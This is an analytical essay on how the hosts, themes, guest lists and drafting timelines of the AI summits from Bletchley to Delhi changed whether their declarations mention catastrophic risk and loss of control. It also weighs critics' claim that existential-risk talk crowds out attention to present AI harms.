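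Identifying who removed a sentence is also harder when more than one actor would have done so. Lukes describes cases in which two people each do enough to change a third person's behaviour. Suppose a host has decided to delete a sentence, and a powerful state demands its deletion on the same day. Either the decision or the demand would have been enough to remove it. Asking whether the sentence would have survived without the state's demand therefore doesn't reveal the pressure that state applied, because the host would have deleted it anyway.

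Motive is the weakest test. Almost every government has some reason to dislike a passage on catastrophic risk, whether it is protecting an AI industry, hoping to attract one or trying to avoid the cost of new rules. A motive is stronger evidence of suppression if it is specific and on record, for instance if the same delegation objected to the same words at an earlier meeting.

Lack of evidence can be a good reason to leave an issue out of a declaration. Lukes argues that cigarette companies did not exercise a power of life and death over the public before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful, because they could not have known. No government can claim the same ignorance about loss of control over AI, because scientists have already described it in some detail. But a government can honestly think that too little is known for a declaration to say anything useful. One way to check is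 to see how it responds to a proposal for further study. Opposing the study would make its explanation less credible.

### Refusal, non-decision and low priority

Summit declarations can omit loss of control over AI for very different reasons. At one summit, a powerful state tells the full session that it will not sign any text mentioning loss of control, and the others give way after an argument. At a second, the host's officials hear that this state might object and delete the passage before any delegation sees it. At a third, the host asks forty governments for their priorities, two of them mention loss of control, and nobody drafts a passage.

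A state that rejects a proposal in the full session is exercising the first face of power. The issue has reached the forum, the conflict is visible and one side wins, so Dahl's method of tracing who prevails would record it. When the United States publicly rejects global governance of AI, other governments may object to the decision, but they can hardly say that the United States has kept the question off the agenda. An open refusal also gives the losing side something to publicize, which may be why the campaigners in Gary wanted a fight.

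The deletion by the host's officials is a non-decision because the demand fails before the forum has to decide on it. A refusal at one meeting can lead to a non-decision at the next. Bachrach and Baratz observed that punishing one party makes threats against others more credible. A public walkout can similarly affect drafters, who may cut a passage a year later without being asked. The state that walked out then benefits from its reputation, as US Steel did. The earlier refusal is only a reason to suspect that this happened. To show it, a researcher would need a drafter's account or a note explaining the cut.

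When a delegation objects to a proposed sentence in a closed drafting group, the objection is a refusal for the delegations in the room, who can argue with it, but a non-decision for the wider membership, who never see the sentence. Anyone who claims that an issue was suppressed therefore has to specify whose agenda they mean.

A government can care about a subject and still give it low priority. It might want a passage at 7 on the scale from 0 to 10, yet rank the subject ninth among the ten it hopes to cover in two days. It might also rank the subject low because it expects to lose, so a low ranking can reflect how it thinks others will react. Drafts can help distinguish suppression from lack of interest, because indifferent governments have little reason to remove a sentence somebody else has already written. Low priority may fully explain why a passage was never drafted. But if a passage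 was in the draft and disappeared while the rest of the text stayed the same length, somebody probably cared enough to remove it.

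## How summit hosts and themes changed what the declarations say about risk

AI summits suit these tests better than most meetings. Many of the same governments have attended all four, and each summit ended with a public text. Drafts of the Paris and Delhi texts are also available because the Council of the European Union circulated them before the summits. The main host changed each time, so readers can compare each host's choices with what governments then endorsed.

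### Five texts in 27 months

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as two sources of danger from frontier AI. Their statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), warns that both could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories called it "especially urgent" to understand these risks and how to address them. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers, make risk-based policies at home and support a research network on frontier AI safety, but they set no limit on what developers may build.

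South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, and governments issued texts on two consecutive days. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". The declaration refers several times to risks from AI but doesn't mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

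Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went much further the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognized that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They gave the examples of a model getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval, and they accepted the need to prevent "misalignment". The word "catastrophic" no longer appeared, but no other text in the series describes loss of control in such detail. The ministers also planned to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

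Sixteen AI companies agreed in Seoul to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out when the risks from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. The leaders' declaration notes the companies' promise, but governments did not accept a comparable condition for stopping in any of the summit texts.

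France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. Three days before it opened, EU members received the text of its declaration, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement uses the word "risks" once, in a sentence about information integrity. In it, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but did not return to the ministers' plan for thresholds. The concrete projects concern AI in the public interest, AI's energy use and its effects on jobs.

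By the Delhi summit of February 2026, the words "risk", "harm" and "safety" had disappeared from the declaration. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, and the one closest to risk is headed "Secure and Trusted AI".

*For People, Planet, and Progress*, by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) at the think tank Carnegie India, counts 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul leaders' text, 6 in the Paris text and none in the Delhi text. These totals seem to include the adjective "safe". The noun "safety" alone follows the same trend, appearing 12, 8, 4 and 0 times in the body of the texts. The Seoul leaders' text uses the word often but doesn't mention loss of control, and neither count captures that omission.

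| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control or alignment | "Safety" or "security" | Concrete commitments | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "issues of control"; "alignment with human intent" | Safety throughout; security only of food and computers | Shared research on frontier safety; risk-based national policies | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 |
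| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Safety, as one of three goals | Support for AI safety institutes | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "severe risks" | "evade human oversight"; "misalignment" | Both, often as a pair | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mostly safety, looking back to earlier summits | Public-interest AI platform; work on energy and jobs | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, by Singh and colleagues' count |
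| Delhi, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Security only | None binding; notes voluntary charters, platforms and guidelines | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency |

France and India both endorsed the ministers' text in Seoul in May 2024, so both governments must have considered loss of control an acceptable subject for a summit declaration at the time. Each later hosted a summit whose declaration omitted it.

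### The name and the working tracks

The UK convened the AI Safety Summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The governments at Bletchley expected "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host has used the name. The Seoul summit was named after the city, France chose "AI Action Summit" and India chose "AI Impact Summit".

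Delegations have to justify raising subjects that don't obviously fit a summit's name, such as AI advice for farmers at a safety summit or loss of control at an impact summit. Indian officials used "impact" to mean practical benefits in farming, health care, education and government services, although the word could also cover a catastrophe.

In May 2024, eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House, the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to France's "AI Action Summit". The change in American AI policy therefore cannot explain why the series dropped "safety" from its title.

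As summits divided their agendas among more themes, the share for safety shrank with each host. The whole Bletchley meeting was about frontier safety. Safety was one of three goals in Seoul. The Paris statement has six priorities, one of which is that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". One of India's seven working groups, called chakras, dealt with "Safe and Trusted AI".

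The tracks mattered in Delhi because they fed the declaration. Crowell & Moring's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Governance*, a law firm's briefing on India's early plans, describes working groups from several countries whose recommendations would lead to a leaders' declaration. A subject without a track would have had nobody to draft a paragraph on it. Loss of control could at best share one track with transparency, reliability and public trust, and the declaration covers that whole track in two short paragraphs.

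The hosts gave public reasons for these choices. The leaders in Seoul argued that safety, innovation and inclusivity depended on one another, so talks on AI governance should cover them all. The aims in the Paris text are to advance the public interest, narrow digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's development goals. In a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said AI was probably the last chance for countries of the Global South to "truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old".

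An official who believes that has a good reason to spend a summit on access to AI, whatever the merits of putting development first. India's choice is also hard to describe as covert control, in Debnam's sense of deliberately keeping an issue out, because India announced its themes months in advance. Themes bring subjects in, too. The Paris summit, for example, was the first in the series to discuss AI's energy use, which the British hosts had left almost entirely out of their declaration.

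### The guest list

The UK chose who attended each part of the closed Bletchley summit. The wider group of 28 countries included China, so the warning about catastrophic harm had the support of both leading AI powers. On the second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and companies would test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten technology organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not on that list and had no part in the arrangement for checking whether a particular model was dangerous.

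The same ten countries and the EU made up the leaders' session in Seoul six months later. There they also affirmed the importance of coordinating their scientific work in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). The ministers' meeting included more countries, but its list omits China, Brazil and Ireland, which had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

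India, by contrast, opened its summit to the public, and more than 100 countries sent delegations. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000, and Singh and colleagues give about 600,000. Krishnan described this openness as a deliberate effort to democratize the summit. Brookings, whose researchers took part, described the event as more a trade show than a policy conference.

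Most of the governments that joined after Bletchley have no frontier developer to regulate, but many of them worry about whether they will get the technology at all. Adding them shifts the median position towards access and away from loss of control, even if no individual government changes its mind. The UK's invitations also influenced the discussion at Bletchley. It invited Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia, but to a meeting about frontier safety, where they would have found it awkward to insist on a different subject.

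### The text closes before the summit opens

A summit declaration is usually written before the summit begins. Member states have to approve a declaration before the European Commission can endorse it for the EU, so Council of the EU papers show how early the text was settled.

Leaders at the Paris summit could endorse its statement or stay out of it, but they had little chance to rewrite it. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) went to the member states' ambassadors on 4 February, and a written vote opened the next day. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the vote ended on 6 February with every delegation in favour. The summit began on 10 February. The text that governments adopted differs from the 7 February version in one sentence, on existing work in AI governance.

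This is close to the take-it-or-leave-it offer that Romer and Rosenthal described for school budgets, except that France could lose two important signatures and still have a declaration.

The schedule for Delhi was similar. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is dated 15 January and was written for a meeting of national officials a week later. Those officials had a revised draft by 10 February. On 15 February the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published recommendations to Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, and his senior colleagues. Some were for the summit, which opened the following day. By then the wording of the declaration was final, and Indian officials could leave suggestions for it unanswered rather than refuse them.

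### Moving a subject to a side event

Side events in Delhi included much discussion of loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's account. These topics were largely absent from the public sessions of political and business leaders. Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on risk. CADE's *EU AI Office to host two sessions at India AI Impact Summit* describes a panel that the office planned on governing advanced AI.

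The programme of India's summit even included a separate series of sessions on safety. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes the closing session of an "International AI Safety Coordination" track, which brought ministers together with safety experts.

A side event has no text to amend, and no government has to take a position there. Campaigners get a room and an audience, so they have less reason to complain of exclusion, but the declaration doesn't change. In the terms of *Power and Poverty*, the side event diverts their demand. This was not necessarily the aim, because experts do useful work at such sessions, and a side event may be the only place where officials can speak about a sensitive subject without instructions from home. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *AI Action Summit*, reported that discussion of AI risks had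 also been sidelined in Paris.

The promises that hosts obtained from companies changed along with the theme. In Delhi, thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, agreeing to publish anonymized findings on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves badly. Both promises are useful, particularly in a country with 22 official languages. Neither concerns the thresholds for severe risk that companies, including some of the same ones, had accepted in Seoul 21 months earlier.

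### The Delhi draft of 10 February

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is the revised draft that EU officials received nine days before the declaration's official date. Its paragraph on security is identical to the one governments adopted. In that paragraph, governments note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognize the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that allow innovation while promoting the public interest.

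The rest of the text barely changed either. The final version corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "fostering" to "foster", and it omits the number of participating countries, which the draft had left blank. A second Council of the EU note, also titled *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), put the same substance forward for endorsement on 13 February. Any bargaining over the treatment of risk must have taken place before 10 February.

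The paragraph on security resembles a sentence in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of actions to address them was "especially urgent". Diplomats often reuse stock phrases, so the match may be a coincidence. But if a drafter started from the Bletchley sentence, they changed risks to "security aspects", cut the reference to action, and replaced urgency with importance.

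The reference to industry is a larger substantive change. In Seoul, ministers recognized that governments should set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models and promote credible outside evaluations of those models. The Delhi text still refers to policy frameworks but puts voluntary action by industry ahead of them, and it does not mention outside evaluation.

The draft of 10 February is labelled "revised", so an earlier version existed, but without it, it is impossible to tell whether anyone deleted a passage on catastrophic risk. There is some evidence, however, that the working groups' vocabulary changed. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) announced a December 2025 event of the "Safe & Trusted AI" working group. By February the heading was "Secure and Trusted AI". According to Singh and colleagues, the same group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared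 collection of tools for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. DGA Group reports that this became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations, and the draft of 10 February already has the new name.

Someone probably removed the word "safety" on purpose, since a lack of interest would not explain why a finished name lost one word while the project survived. DGA Group thought outside pressure had softened parts of the declaration but did not name the source. The American delegation is the obvious candidate because JD Vance, the US vice-president, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. His remark is evidence of a motive, but only a drafter's account or an earlier draft could show that the US asked for the change. DGA Group also noted that "inclusivity", a central theme of Modi's own speech, was missing from the final text. The working group on inclusion had become a section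 on "access". Whoever pressed for these changes objected to more than one kind of language, and perhaps had no particular concern with catastrophic risk.

The evidence on loss of control is much weaker. Neither of the February drafts has a passage on it, and a repository of testing tools would not have addressed it. India had just co-chaired the Paris summit, whose statement omitted the subject, so any official who used that statement as a model would have had no passage on it to delete. Loss of control most likely dropped out when India chose the theme and the tracks, before negotiations over the wording began.

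### Why the US and the UK refused in Paris

The US and the UK endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and both Seoul texts, but not the Paris statement. Both countries had changed governments since Seoul, with Labour taking office in the UK in July 2024 and Trump in the US in January 2025.

The United States objected to regulation. In Paris, Vance called for more attention to AI's opportunities and argued that Europe's rules were excessive and could hold back innovation. The UK had nearly the opposite complaint. Singh and colleagues quote the government's explanation that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on AI's effects on national security. Days later, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

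These were open refusals, so they belong to the first face of power. They also show that leaving catastrophic risk out of a text does not guarantee a signature. The US refused to sign a statement that did not mention it, and the UK refused to sign the same statement partly because it lacked substance.

A year later both countries endorsed the Delhi declaration. According to the Oman Observer, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had just told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings reconciles the speech with the endorsement by pointing to the declaration's references to voluntary and non-binding cooperation. On this reading, the US accepts such cooperation but rejects binding rules and new international bodies.

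The wording supports Brookings. "Voluntary" appears ten times in the Delhi declaration, once in the Paris statement and never in the Bletchley Declaration. In Paris, governments reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI, and called for coordination in international governance. The Delhi text does not mention the UN or use the word "governance". Governance is the best candidate for why the US refused to sign in Paris but signed in Delhi, since neither text mentions loss of control.

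On the day Kratsios spoke, India and the US also signed a bilateral statement in favour of an approach friendly to entrepreneurs. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, as well. It would have been awkward for the US to refuse a new partner's summit declaration, whatever it contained.

Britain's signing of the Delhi declaration is harder to explain by the reasons it gave for refusing the Paris statement. The Delhi declaration is no clearer on global governance, and on national security it only recommends more study of "potential security aspects". A government that cared mainly about those two matters should have refused both texts. Britain's published explanation covers only the refusal. It may have refused in Paris to avoid splitting from the United States, or it may have signed in Delhi because it saw no harm in such a mild text.

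### Did a weaker text bring more signatures?

The totals suggest that dropping the warning about risk won more endorsements. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the strong warning at Bletchley, and 90 endorsed the Delhi text, which has no warning. (Some reports give 92 countries for Delhi because they count the EU and IFAD as countries.) The 0-to-10 model predicts a similar pattern, since every state in it accepts a text at 0.

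Every country represented at Bletchley endorsed its declaration, so the guest list limited the number of signatories to 28. Of those 28 countries, 26 also signed the Delhi declaration, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Among the governments that saw both texts, the weaker Delhi declaration therefore has slightly fewer signatures.

Of the other 64 countries on the Delhi list, 21 are EU members that had no seat of their own at Bletchley, although the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined it later. The remaining 42 were not at Bletchley, so comparing the lists cannot show whether they would have accepted the declaration's warning.

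The Seoul ministers' statement has the strongest wording on loss of control in the series. Twenty-five of the 27 countries that signed it, including the US, the UK and India, later endorsed the Delhi declaration. In 2024, those 25 did not need loss of control to be left out in order to sign. China may have stayed off the Seoul list because of the stronger wording, but we cannot tell why from the list alone.

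India also gained signatures without changing the text. On Friday 20 February, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had more than 70 signatures and hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The government delayed publication by a day to collect more. By Saturday evening, 88 countries and organizations had signed, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). An official copy, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89, and Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala later brought the total to 92. The text had not changed since 10 February, so these late gains came from time and diplomatic effort.

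The best evidence that mild wording attracts support comes from comparing two documents from the Delhi summit. Besides the declaration, governments there drew up a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Singh and colleagues count only 25 countries and international organizations that endorsed the charter, but 92 endorsed the declaration, in which they only "take note" of the charter. According to DGA Group, the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some other summit products that it thought duplicated UN work. However, the charter may have had fewer endorsements because it reached fewer governments in time.

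Weak wording on governance may well have helped India win the American signature. There is no comparable evidence that silence on catastrophic risk won over dozens of countries, and India had little to give up by staying silent because it wanted a summit about access anyway. In Dowding's terms, the US may have been lucky rather than powerful, getting a text that doesn't mention loss of control mainly because the host had other priorities.

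For anyone worried about loss of control, the signatures on the Bletchley Declaration are also more informative than those on the Delhi declaration. By endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, China and the US accepted in writing that frontier AI might cause catastrophic harm. Both countries also signed the Delhi declaration, but this doesn't show whether they still think so.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress for all and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". In August 2026 the government put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of delivering these aims, as the Swiss Federal Council announced in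 *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

The Swiss have gone back to naming the summit after a city, as the South Koreans did. Officials told ThePrint that they chose the name to fit the ideals of inclusivity and neutrality. A city name makes it easier for a delegation to raise an unwelcome subject than "Impact" did. The word "safe" has also returned, but it describes how people use AI. The Seoul ministers were concerned with what a model might do by itself, such as deceiving the people who oversee it or copying itself without permission. A drafter could include those risks under "safe use" only by reading the phrase broadly.

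Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland could start talks on an institution like CERN to audit AI models for countries that cannot afford to test them. The proposal would appeal both to governments that want access and to those that fear loss of control, and the summit would have to discuss what auditors should look for. The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit after Geneva, in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

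## The case that catastrophic risk crowds out other concerns

The theory of agenda control can also support the opposite complaint, that governments have talked about catastrophe too much. Some critics think so, and see this talk as itself a mobilization of bias because it makes certain harms count as serious and certain people count as experts. Their main example is the Bletchley summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with the misuse of frontier AI, unexpected leaps in its abilities and loss of control. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, fairness and all the other effects AI might have on society.

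Critics of the focus on catastrophic risk have different priorities. Scholars of AI ethics want governments to discuss discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Many developing countries want access to AI and the means to govern it. Critics of the industry want governments to stop treating AI companies as the authorities on catastrophic risk.

### Harms that already have victims

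Scholars made this complaint before the summits began. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the paper's authors objected. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell. She thought the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters, and called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

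Mitchell and three co-authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they argued that hype about AI "steers the discourse" towards imagined "powerful digital minds", in a statement reproduced in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The Distributed AI Research Institute, where one of them works, summarized their view in its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which says the harms are present and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. How the danger is framed matters because the obvious response to a future machine is to study it, while the obvious response to an employer or a police force using software today is to regulate the employer or the police.

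Alex Hanna, the institute's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender listed such harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft through management software, and traumatic, badly paid work labelling data. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing research that misdirects regulators towards "imaginary scenarios". They also compared chatbots to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and denied that the models could reason. That comparison is less convincing now, but their complaint about attention doesn't depend on it, because real future dangers can take up regulators' time too.

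Two days before Bletchley, more than 100 organizations and experts, including trade union confederations, Amnesty International and Mozilla, made a similar case in an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The letter, quoted in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), called the summit "a closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. The signatories gave examples of people fired by an algorithm or refused fair treatment for a loan because of their postcode. They did not dismiss future risks, but argued that dealing with present ones would lay the foundations for managing them. In *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 added that only a very few selected representatives of civil society were taking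 part in the main discussions.

This complaint meets the five tests for suppression fairly well. Organized groups asked for the subject to be covered, the UK government set the programme, and plenty of evidence about the harms already existed. The government said existing international processes could deal better with bias and misinformation. It had announced its focus in advance, so its choice was no more covert than India's choice of themes for the Delhi summit. Anyone who says India's agenda suppressed loss of control should accept that Britain's marginalized discrimination.

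If attention to catastrophe had been crowding out the harms on the scholars' list, those harms should have gained ground when later summit hosts dropped catastrophic risk from the agenda. They gained a little in Paris, where governments took up AI's effects on jobs and energy use. The Delhi summit does not fit the theory well. Its declaration also omits catastrophic risk, but Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, judge that it falls short on human rights.

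They also describe a "participation paradox". Civil society groups get more and more invitations to speak on panels but have almost no part in setting agendas or making decisions. India gave them accredited sessions, yet kept them out on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. The summit series has no secretariat and no standard way of turning outside submissions into text, so campaigners must start again with each host. These obstacles remained after the theme changed, which suggests that the way hosts run summits excludes these groups more than any particular subject does.

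### Access first

The Group of 77 (G77), a coalition of developing countries at the UN, often speaks jointly with China. At the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, Uruguay said on the group's behalf that AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". In the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the group asks for permanent programmes to build skills and institutions, and money to pay for them. It argues that AI governance cannot succeed if only the countries with the most advanced technology shape it.

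The South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, used almost the same words about development at the meeting. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it requested a Global Fund on AI, mandatory technology transfer and national control over data that companies use for training, among other things. These requests are urgent partly because, according to its earlier *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), 1.2 billion people in developing countries will reach working age in the next decade, and their governments want AI to create decent jobs rather than remove them.

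Part of the complaint is about how many countries take part. Twenty-eight countries attended the Bletchley summit, whereas 163 sent delegations to the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. An open meeting can still exclude governments that cannot afford to travel, and in April 2026 the G77 asked for travel support for its members' representatives.

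Some scholars go further and object to how the debate is framed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticizes wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", a phrase one of its authors had used elsewhere. These scholars point to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate large language models. They question why existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, should rank first, though they do not want governments to ignore it. They also think the usual lists of immediate harms fit the global South badly.

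The South Centre's own evidence is mixed. The South Centre says that AI discussions have followed the priorities of a few large economies and technology companies, but also that they tend to consider only AI's positive potential and minimize its downsides. It asked the Dialogue to hear from more critics of the technology. Fear of AI can hardly have displaced everything else in discussions that play down its dangers. The charge of exclusion is stronger, because it rests on which countries were invited. The countries Britain left out could have made the same objection if it had invited the same 28 countries to discuss AI in farming.

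### Experts with something to sell

Critics of the industry ask who gains when people believe that AI could be catastrophic. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI) advertise its power and so help to attract investment. AGI is roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The institute says the warnings also encourage governments to see a race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools away from China, which has led to export controls, and that they reduce policy to a choice between speeding up and slowing down.

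The institute's point about expertise is its most useful for understanding agenda control. If the main question is what a future system might do, the people who build it seem the natural ones to ask. Nurses know what happens when a hospital brings in AI, and parents know about facial recognition in their children's classrooms, but neither group can say much about a machine that does not exist yet. The choice of question then determines who gets invited, as in Bachrach and Baratz's second face of power.

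Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette manufacturers. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives, he argues, use a new method, directing attention to harms that have not happened. He notes that a US government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. Moments later she praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and some months after that, he writes, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

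The sequence suggests, but doesn't show, that the warning caused the weaker rules. AI changed a great deal between 2021 and 2023, which could also explain why officials lengthened their list of risks. Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors, and he takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. It could equally be a reason to take the AI companies' warnings seriously, since firms don't normally tell customers that a product might kill them.

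The argument returned in September 2026, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points out that they did so just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She thinks their sincerity doesn't matter, because talk of extinction is convenient for them either way. She also notes that AI shares fell during the same round of warnings, so any financial benefit was not immediate.

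This criticism risks the fault Merelman found in the theory of nondecisions. If critics treat a company's denial of danger as concealment and its admission of danger as advertising, nothing the company says could count in its favour. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute comes close to this position. It quotes Anthropic saying in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and concludes that such announcements serve only to manufacture public trust. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that almost every version of the companies' pitch "sounds suspicious", because people who hear that the technology may be disastrous ask why anyone is racing to build it.

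A company's actions are better evidence of its concern about catastrophic risk than its statements are. It gives something up when it supports a binding limit on its most profitable model, but not when it asks only for voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril applies this standard to the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 and says that none of them observed one.

### Testing the distraction hypothesis

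Each of these arguments depends on the assumption that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption on individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

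Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ only in topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each type of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

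| Effect of reading about existential risk | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

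The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The main evidence of distraction is a 0.42-point fall in that concern in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.051 after adjustment for the number of tests). Study 3, which was larger and partly meant to replicate the earlier results, found no such fall.

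This is good evidence against a simple form of the hypothesis, in which reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because each participant read five items once. The ratings in the table also let participants score every danger highly, whereas a minister with one speaking slot has to choose among them. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes much further, treating the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

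Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work at advocacy and communications organizations, have also tested messages. They argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, and they find that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, existential risk has never had the hold on public opinion that its critics fear, though it might still have one on officials.

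### How a forum divides its hours

A government or a summit can neglect a subject without anyone caring less about it, because meeting time is limited. Suppose a summit has eight sessions and its host moves three of them from discrimination to loss of control. Delegates might rate the importance of discrimination 9 out of 10 both before and after the meeting, but the subject would still have lost three sessions.

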